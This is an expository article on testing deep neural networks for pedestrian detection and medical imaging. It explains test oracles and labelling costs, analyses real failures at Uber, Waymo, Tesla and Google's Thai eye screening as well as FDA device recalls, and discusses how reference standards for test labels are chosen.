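# Testing deep neural networks for driving and medical imaging: the cost of test oracles and the difficulty of finding faults

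## What a test oracle is and why neural networks depend on human ones

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Carmakers use such networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to flag signs of disease on X-rays and other scans. Before anyone relies on a network, somebody has to test it by running it on images and comparing its answers with the right ones. Running the network takes little effort, but getting the right answers is hard because most images need a person to look at them, usually a specialist in the case of medical scans. In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct for a given test input. It can be a person, a rule or another program.

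Two imaginary systems, with numbers invented for the arithmetic, serve as examples throughout. A pedestrian detector draws a box around every pedestrian in images from a car's forward-facing camera, and an emergency brake acts on those boxes. A chest X-ray classifier gives each film a score between 0 and 1 for collapsed lung (pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall) and flags any film above a chosen threshold for a radiologist.

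### How developers train a network, and what a test consists of

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The numbers pass through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a constant and φ the activation function. A common choice of φ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3 and a constant of 0, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. A network repeats this step thousands or millions of times, and the numbers in the last layer are its answer, such as the corners of a box or a score for collapsed lung. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on testing such networks, describes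 how the first layers of an image network detect edges and colours and deeper layers combine these into noses, wheels or headlights.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers collect images and have people attach a *label* to each, which is the answer recorded as correct for that input, such as a box around a pedestrian or "collapsed lung present". A training algorithm then measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, many times over. For n labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for weights w that make the average penalty small:

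(1/n) Σ L(F(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

F is the network, and L is the penalty for a difference between its output and the label. Developers influence the trained network by choosing the images, labels and layers. They do not write the rules it follows and, as Pei and colleagues point out, they mostly do not know them.

A test has the same parts for a network as for any other program. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes a tester who picks an input, works out the expected outcome, runs the program and compares the two outcomes. In this account, the oracle both predicts the expected outcome and makes the comparison, which gives a verdict of pass or fail. For the X-ray classifier, the comparison is trivial (flagged or not, against present or absent), and nearly all the expense is in working out the expected outcome. The pedestrian detector also needs a rule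 for the comparison, because its box will never match a hand-drawn box pixel for pixel.

A label is a stored prediction of the right answer for an image, and it stays usable for as long as that answer stays the same. Without labels, a person who judges a network's outputs right or wrong has to judge them again after each retraining, because retraining can change any output.

A "fail" verdict can refer to three different things. A *misprediction* is one output that is wrong for its input. A *fault* is the underlying weakness that causes a group of related mispredictions. If the detector overlooks people in wheelchairs in 40 of 50 test images, there are 40 mispredictions but probably only one fault, which might be that the training images contained hardly any wheelchairs. A *system failure* is harmful or forbidden behaviour of the whole product, such as a car hitting someone or a patient with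 a collapsed lung being sent home untreated. Some papers call every misprediction a fault, which makes their count of "faults found" a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the tests uncovered.

### Programs without an oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Textbook writers assumed that there was an oracle, meaning that whoever ran a test would know the correct output. Elaine Weyuker challenged this assumption in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

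Weyuker described three classes of such programs. Some are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Others produce so much output that nobody can check all of it. In the third class, the tester misunderstands what the program should do and so relies on the wrong oracle.

Image networks partly fit all three classes. Patel and Hierons give machine learning as an example of the first, in which the answer is unknown. A pedestrian detector fits this class loosely, because any passer-by can see the pedestrian, but the answer for a new image is unknown until somebody looks at it. A chest film is closer to Weyuker's case, because a radiologist may be unable to determine the answer from the film alone. The volume is also large, since a camera that delivers 10 images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, each showing any number of people. Misunderstandings arise in the labels. If the labelling instructions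 do not cover a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a person on a billboard, each labeller will decide independently, and the tester will compare the network's output with labels that follow no agreed rule.

### Sorting a list and spotting a pedestrian

A routine that sorts numbers has an easy oracle. A tester can check its output with a few lines of code, without having the correct list in advance. The code checks that no number is smaller than the one before it and that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. For a list of a million numbers, the first check takes 999,999 comparisons, which a laptop finishes in a moment, and the same code works for every list.

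Barr and colleagues have a vocabulary for how good such a check is. They define a test oracle D as a function that returns true or false for a test a, and they allow it to have no answer for some tests. Beside it they put the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right:

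sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)

complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

Together, the two checks on the sorted list are sound and complete. Without the second check, the oracle is still complete but no longer sound, because a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.

Nobody has found such a pair of checks for a pedestrian box. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, which assumes a full specification of what each component should do. They suggested that no such specification may exist for recognising a pedestrian, because "pedestrian" is a human category, and evidence indicates that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. On this view, developers train detectors because they cannot write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians.

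Some partial rules exist. For example, Salay and colleagues note that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet (about 2.7 metres) tall, so a program can reject any taller box. As an oracle, this rule is complete for practical purposes, since it accepts every correct box, but it is far from sound, since it also accepts boxes around dustbins, road signs and empty pavement. If the detector misses someone, there is no box to measure. Checking for crashes, the oracle that takes the least effort in ordinary software, does not help either, because a network that misses a pedestrian still returns well-formed output.

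Checking whether a network has correctly boxed the pedestrians in a street image takes the same ability as finding them. A program that could do this for any street image would itself be a better pedestrian detector than the one under test, and its owners would use it in the car instead. The oracle for an image network is so often human because people have this ability independently of the network.

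Salay and colleagues reject the labelled training images as a substitute for the missing specification. The training set is necessarily incomplete, and training has already fitted the network to it as closely as it could. A test therefore needs other images, which need labels of their own.

### How much to check, and how hard it is to check

Harman, Kim and colleagues complained in 2010 that researchers working on test data generation tended to forget the person who has to check the results. They called this person's effort the oracle cost, which Barr and colleagues divide into two parts. The *quantitative* cost is the amount of checking, which testers reduce by running fewer or shorter tests. The *qualitative* cost is the difficulty of each check, which depends on how easily a person can understand the test.

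Research on the qualitative costs of human oracles began with ordinary software. Afshan and McMinn (2011), in *An Investigation into Qualitative Human Oracle Costs*, describe automatic generators that fill fields such as "country", "name" or "date" with arbitrary-looking values, which are likely to make a tester spend extra time working out what the case is supposed to be. Barr and colleagues report a later experiment that used a language model to steer the generator towards readable strings, which people judged faster and more accurately.

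A street scene with a dozen pedestrians needs a dozen boxes, each easy for almost anyone to draw. A chest film needs only a yes or no, but a small lung collapse may show only as a faint line near the edge of the lung, and seeing it takes training. The price of a labelled test set depends on both the number of labels and the skill they require. A tester who reduces the number of images by choosing the strangest ones, or by having a program distort ordinary ones, may leave the annotator with those that are hardest to judge.

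Most older research does not help much here. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles and related areas from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification, 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 with obvious anomalies such as crashes. Only 56, about 8%, addressed what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

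In 2017, Pei and colleagues identified two limits in how neural networks were then tested. The first was that labeling data took "prohibitively expensive human effort". In their example, malware detection, even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it, and running it in a closed environment is slow. The second limit was low coverage. Developers usually split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, and the test set may exercise only a small part of what the network has learned. (Their paper, *DeepXplore*, introduced a measure of this called neuron coverage, which has had a mixed record since.) Each limit makes the other worse, because rare situations are the ones missing from the test set, and collecting more images to catch them means labeling more images, most of them ordinary.

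Labelling remains a problem. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how testers risk missing failures if they label too little and wasting money if they label too much. Language models now do some of the oracle's work for everyday software, but according to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of that research, an oracle that relies only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

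### A correct box and a safe car

Testing the whole product seems to avoid the need for human labels, because testers can tell whether a car hit someone without drawing boxes around the people in its camera images.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, did this for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They wrote 38 scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian in the car's path and 13 with an object, such as a cone or a sphere, that the car must not brake for. They could then randomly vary each scenario's numerical settings by up to 10% without labelling anything, because the simulator always reports whether there was a collision.

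The same project shows how much this system oracle's verdicts can differ from those of an oracle for the component. For the detector on its own, Borg and colleagues counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the true box, divided by the area the two boxes cover together, was at least 0.5. They show two boxes that scored 0.3 and 0.4 and so counted as mispredictions. Both were around real pedestrians, and braking would have been right if those pedestrians had been in the car's path. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of simulated and physical testing of self-driving cars, calls testing the network alone ineffective for cars in production, since nobody can trace how small single errors lead to a failure on the road.

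That is a good argument for adding system tests but not for dropping component tests, because a drive without a collision is weak evidence that the detector worked correctly. Suppose a car should brake for a pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of them, and an alert driver prevents a collision in 99% of those misses. The component oracle would then find 100 mispredictions and the system oracle one collision. A tester with time for only 1,000 encounters would expect ten mispredictions and would most likely see no collision.

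A collision also doesn't show which part of the car was at fault. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems module by module, gives each module its own oracle, which looks for errors in that module's output. To check that these oracles had identified the right module, the researchers reran the failed scenarios, replacing that module's outputs with perfect ones from its first error onward. For the perception module, the perfect outputs were the true boxes from the simulator CARLA. Finding the cause therefore still took a component oracle. CARLA could supply the true boxes because a simulator holds the position of everything in its scene, and the 139,526 test images for SMIRK's detector got their boxes the same way. A photograph of a real street comes with no such record, so a person has to draw the boxes.

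In medicine the system oracle is weaker still. It may take days to learn whether a missed collapsed lung harmed the patient, and the harm may be discovered at another hospital or never. A patient whom the classifier wrongly cleared may also not get the further scan that would have exposed the mistake. To judge the classifier's output before release, a tester needs a radiologist to read the image.

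## Failures on the road and in the clinic that testing before release missed

Researchers can rerun a simulated crash with one module's outputs replaced by perfect ones, but investigators of a real crash have only the records. The clearest records of a crash involving a pedestrian come from Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

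### A pedestrian classified as a vehicle and a bicycle

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before an automated test car hit a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lets readers separate errors of perception (working out what is around the car), errors of planning (predicting where those things will go and choosing what to do) and errors by the person behind the wheel.

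The car had cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its software sorted every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". This is how it classified the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
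| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The perception software never classified her as a pedestrian. This misclassification need not have been fatal, since a car should also brake for a bicycle crossing its lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the planning software discarded its record of the object's earlier positions. Without that record, it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It instead treated her as stationary, or assumed she would follow her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would.

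Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From the recorded speed of 44 mph (19.7 m/s), the braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car covers about 25 metres and slows to 14.8 m/s. The rest of the stop takes 14.8² / (2 × 7), or about 16 metres, for a total of about 41 metres. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, and it could still have stopped. By the time the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop.

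Even then, the software held off braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about hard braking for false alarms. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that situation, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to catch such errors, but she had spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she kept her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency brake to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The built-in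 brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. A staged test in which a dummy with a bicycle crossed a closed road at night at various speeds would very probably have exposed the planning error. Uber already owned motorised dummies, which it used to train its operators to look out for such pedestrians. Tests of the perception software on labelled images could have found the misclassifications, but they would not have shown how the planner handled them.

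### Waymo's taxis and stopped school buses

In Tempe, both perception and planning failed. Waymo's driverless taxis began passing stopped school buses in 2025, which the company attributed to a fault in planning. Drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation that October in response to a media report about one of the cars (Michigan Public, 2025).

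Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could drive on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature did not cause this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A waiting car could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

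According to this account, the cars were already yielding to the buses, so a better bus detector would not have helped. Waymo needed to run a stopped-bus scenario on every new release, long enough to see whether the car stayed stopped. A simulator can act as the oracle, as in the SMIRK scenarios, by failing the car if it moves past the bus while the stop arm is out.

The update reached every car by 17 November, but the problem may have continued. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings that school year, including one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

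In another case, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hit. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain why the assistant got it wrong or how the car's software had classified the signals, so it is unclear how much the car's perception contributed to the error. A useful test would ask remote assistants the same question about recorded scenes with known answers, at the speed and picture quality they work with.

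Later that month, NHTSA began a separate investigation after a Waymo taxi struck a child (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A collision alone does not show whether a car detected a child late, predicted the child's path wrongly or had no time to stop.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone, which glare or dust can blind, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the images are too poor and warn the driver.

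In an investigation of Tesla's FSD opened in October 2024, NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it reviewed did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed other crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning software and estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to a more thorough investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

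The cameras here missed vehicles, and the software did not detect that they were performing poorly. NHTSA's summary records how late the warnings came but not where the drivers were looking, so we can't tell from it whether an attentive driver would have braked in time.

Tesla could have tested for this by driving behind another vehicle, towards a low sun or through dust, and timing the warning. Labelling the camera images would be difficult, because glare that hides the vehicle ahead from the camera may also hide it from the person drawing the box around it. The vehicle's true position would then have to come from another sensor, such as radar.

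### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google ran into a related problem with image quality in Thailand. Its network examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for a reading, which could take ten weeks. The network could in principle deliver one in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

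For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the network. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the network rejected more than a fifth of their images. Such a difference between the inputs used in development and those encountered in use is called a *distribution shift*.

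Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking photographs. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of one day.

An earlier evaluation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all good enough to read. It measured how often the network was right when it gave an answer, so it could not have revealed how often the network would reject an image. If a network rejects 20 out of 100 images and reads 90% of the rest correctly, only 72 of the 100 get a correct reading.

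A tester could have measured the network's rejection rate without a specialist's help by running it on every photograph that a few clinics took in an ordinary week and counting the rejections. This requires no labels, although labels would be needed to check whether the rejections were justified.

The reported harm from rejected images was unnecessary travel, missed work and worry. Rejecting a doubtful image is also cautious, because a network that guessed might miss disease. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images with the patients' records before anyone had to travel.

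The network's readings seem to have been more reliable in use than its procedure for bad images. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and reported an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists checked every image, so patients did not depend on the network alone.

### Recalls of medical devices

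Recall records cover many more products than a field study can, but in far less detail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not all of them for imaging, with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recall events. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

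Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) fell within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That route does not require a prospective test on patients. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a weakness shared by several devices could appear several times in the total.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices from publicly traded manufacturers, the odds were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies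 to launch faster. Another possible reason is that their devices are more widely used, so more people can notice a problem.

A second analysis makes the link between missing validation and recalls look less certain. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall hazard (the risk of recall at any given time) of devices with published studies. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no difference), so the data are compatible with no link or even a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall" is stronger than this interval supports.

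The first set of numbers is also in some doubt, because the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA was "not able to confirm" them. Neither analysis measured whether a product became less accurate in routine use. A recall shows that somebody found a problem and acted on it, so a gradual decline that nobody measured would not appear in the database. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, although an update is an obvious way to repair a network.

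They propose prospective evaluation before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Prospective evaluation of the X-ray classifier would mean running it on films as they arrive at several hospitals, poor ones included, and comparing its output with radiologists' readings before anyone relies on it.

### How quickly errors cause harm and come to light

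In Tempe, Uber's test car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Only the operator could have intervened, and she was alone because Uber had cut the crew from two to one the previous autumn. A crash like this is hard to overlook, and Uber suspended its road tests the next day. Even a traffic violation without a crash can leave evidence. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that film passing vehicles.

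Unlike a failure on the road, a missed finding on a chest film has no witnesses. A radiologist usually has minutes or hours to catch the error, much longer than a driver has, but needs a reason to look closely at a film that the classifier has not flagged. A missed collapsed lung may show within days, but a missed small tumour may take years to cause symptoms, and even then the error is discovered only if someone goes back to the old image. The Thai programme guarded against unnoticed errors by having specialists check every image, which is effective but uses up the expert time that the network was supposed to save.

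Recall dates also suggest that faults are dealt with sooner in cars than in medical devices. Waymo had replaced the faulty software in every car 89 days after releasing it. Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. However, one company's response is not a fair sample of the car industry, and the median leaves out devices whose problems nobody has found yet.

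Driving errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. It also told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo, it thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

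### What accident and recall reports leave out

None of these cases gives a failure rate. Waymo reported 12 citations, but calculating a rate would also require the number of times its cars had met a stopped school bus. Twelve failures would be a rate of 1% in 1,200 encounters and 0.01% in 120,000. Dividing by miles driven would not help much, because cars drive most miles without passing a school bus. The count of 12 is also uncertain, since it includes only violations that led to a citation.

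Accident records also omit errors that somebody corrected in time. If the operator in Tempe had been watching the road, she would probably have braked, and the same software fault might have left only a log entry. Uber's earlier accidents gave little warning of the fault, and anyone who planned tests from them would have focused on rear-end collisions. Of the 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the Uber car, usually from behind. The others involved a bollard, a parked car and two acts of vandalism by passers-by.

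The right test is also much easier to identify after an accident. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In a simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence of how the car would respond to someone pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley.

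## Deciding what the right answer is for a test image

To catch faults before an accident, a tester needs images with known right answers. The *reference standard* is the procedure, agreed beforehand, for producing those answers, or labels. For the chest X-ray classifier, it might be one radiologist's opinion, the majority opinion of three, or a CT scan from the same day. For the pedestrian detector, it is usually a group of people applying a written guide. Two teams with different standards can test the same network on the same images and report very different error rates, even if neither team makes a mistake.

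### One radiologist, a vote or a discussion

Asking one specialist is quickest because each image is read only once, but the labels then omit whatever that specialist overlooks. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) gives an idea of how much one reader can miss. It describes 1,018 chest CT scans in which four experienced radiologists looked for nodules, small growths that may be early cancer. Each radiologist marked the scans alone, then saw the others' marks without names and gave a final opinion, which did not have to match theirs. Of the 2,669 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one radiologist marked, only 928, about 35%, were marked by all four.

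Suppose a network finds only the 928 nodules that all four radiologists marked. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it detects, is 100% if the tester counts only those nodules as true cases, but 35% if one radiologist's mark is enough.

The second look left much of the disagreement unresolved. In a smaller LIDC study by Armato and others, four radiologists together marked 71 nodules of this size in the first round, and all four agreed on 24. After seeing each other's marks, they had 59 between them and agreed on 27. Of the 59, 17 had the support of only one radiologist. Oversight can't explain those 17, because the other three had seen each mark and decided against it.

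*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared grades from single readers, a majority vote and a discussion on photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy. They then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in live sessions, until they agreed. This procedure is called *adjudication*. According to the agreed grades, 210 of 1,813 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists had individually found 74%, 75% and 82% of these cases, and their majority vote found 88%. In 22 of the 25 cases the vote missed, the majority had seen no disease at all.

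A vote takes three readings per image and can still discard the right answer. If one specialist notices a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and two overlook it, they outvote the one who was right. In a discussion, that specialist can point it out. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and their majority differed from the adjudicated grade 193 times. Of these differences, 69 came from missed microaneurysms and 39 from disagreement over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

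Adjudication requires three specialists to read every image and discuss each one they disagree on. Krause and colleagues adjudicated their validation images but only 0.22% of the images they used to develop their network. The same three specialists gave both the individual and the final grades, so we don't know whether another three would have reached the same final grades. Like any standard based on reading, adjudication also leaves out images that nobody can read properly, which made up 145 of their original 1,958 images. Such images were a large part of the problem in the Thai clinics.

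### Biopsy and later follow-up

Careful readers can agree on a wrong answer if the image doesn't show the disease clearly. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may settle their disagreements, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Germany's programme nevertheless detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to programme data cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

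A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine, is much better evidence of whether a suspicious area is cancer. It usually takes days rather than minutes, but the larger problem is that doctors only take biopsies from patients already suspected of having the disease. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and radiologists send 70 of them for a biopsy. If a network detects those 70 and none of the other 30, its sensitivity measured against the biopsies is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 70%. If the tester labelled every woman without a biopsy as healthy, a better network that also detects 15 of the other 30 would appear to raise 15 false alarms.

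A biopsy is no use for diagnosing a collapsed lung, but a CT scan can supply the right answer instead. Doctors order CT scans for patients who are badly injured or whose X-rays are puzzling, so a test set made only of X-rays with a matching CT scan leaves out most ordinary patients, as one that relies on biopsies does.

Researchers can narrow the gap by giving the better examination to some patients whose first result was normal. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, women were eligible if they had a normal mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, and half of those who joined were to have an MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports the cancers found by MRI first because the main outcome needed 27 months of follow-up.

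Follow-up covers everyone, including patients nobody suspected of having the disease, but it can take years. The MASAI trial compared the usual two readings of each mammogram with a procedure in which AI software decided whether a mammogram got one reading or two and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026) that 105,934 women entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The two-year follow-up was complete by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the results appeared in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman entered.

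There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's requirement that the AI group do no more than 20% worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If interval cancers are counted as misses, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). These results are for radiologists and software together, so they don't give the software's own error rate.

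*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The analysis counted only cancers found by screening, so it could not show how many were missed.

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. In the month the trial's final results appeared, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) was already comparing version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A tester would therefore report an improvement if the test set contained only cancers found at screening, but not if it contained only interval cancers.

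Follow-up can also produce wrong labels. A slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms within two years, and a small collapsed lung may heal before anyone looks for it, so an image that showed the condition is labeled "absent". A later diagnosis also doesn't establish that the disease was visible on the earlier image. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and classified each as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative. Even with follow-up, the label still depended on readers, who now knew that a cancer had been diagnosed later.

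### What a labelling guide for pedestrians has to settle

Even specialists need written grading rules. Some of the specialists in Krause and colleagues' study had counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina as a sign of swelling that needed referral, but the standard was one disc diameter, the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. The team settled this during adjudication and dropped the earlier grades for swelling from its analysis.

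The right answer for a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car depends almost entirely on the dataset's labeling rules. In Waymo's public dataset, camera boxes cover only the visible part of a person. In the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, annotators draw one box around the visible part and another around the whole body, guessing where the hidden part is, as Gilroy (2021) explains in *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification Using Keypoint Detection*. The EuroCity Persons dataset sorts hidden pedestrians into three levels, the highest for people more than 80% out of sight. Under CAM2's guidelines, mostly copied from those of a 2007 object-recognition contest, annotators skip objects that are less than 10–20% visible and decide for themselves whether to skip very small ones.

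A distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels tall, so KITTI, a widely used set of street images recorded from a car, sets a minimum height of 25 pixels, or 40 at an easier level of the test. It also has areas labelled "don't care", where annotators left objects without boxes. Sitting people and cyclists have their own classes, so a "pedestrian" box around a man on a bench is wrong. *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020) lists things that annotators labelled but the detection test ignores, including animals and bicycle racks.

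Labelers also need a rule for images of people, such as those on posters. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) replaced the question "Is it a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones: whether the object is a real human, and what the person is doing. The first question excludes a face on a billboard, and the second excludes a cyclist.

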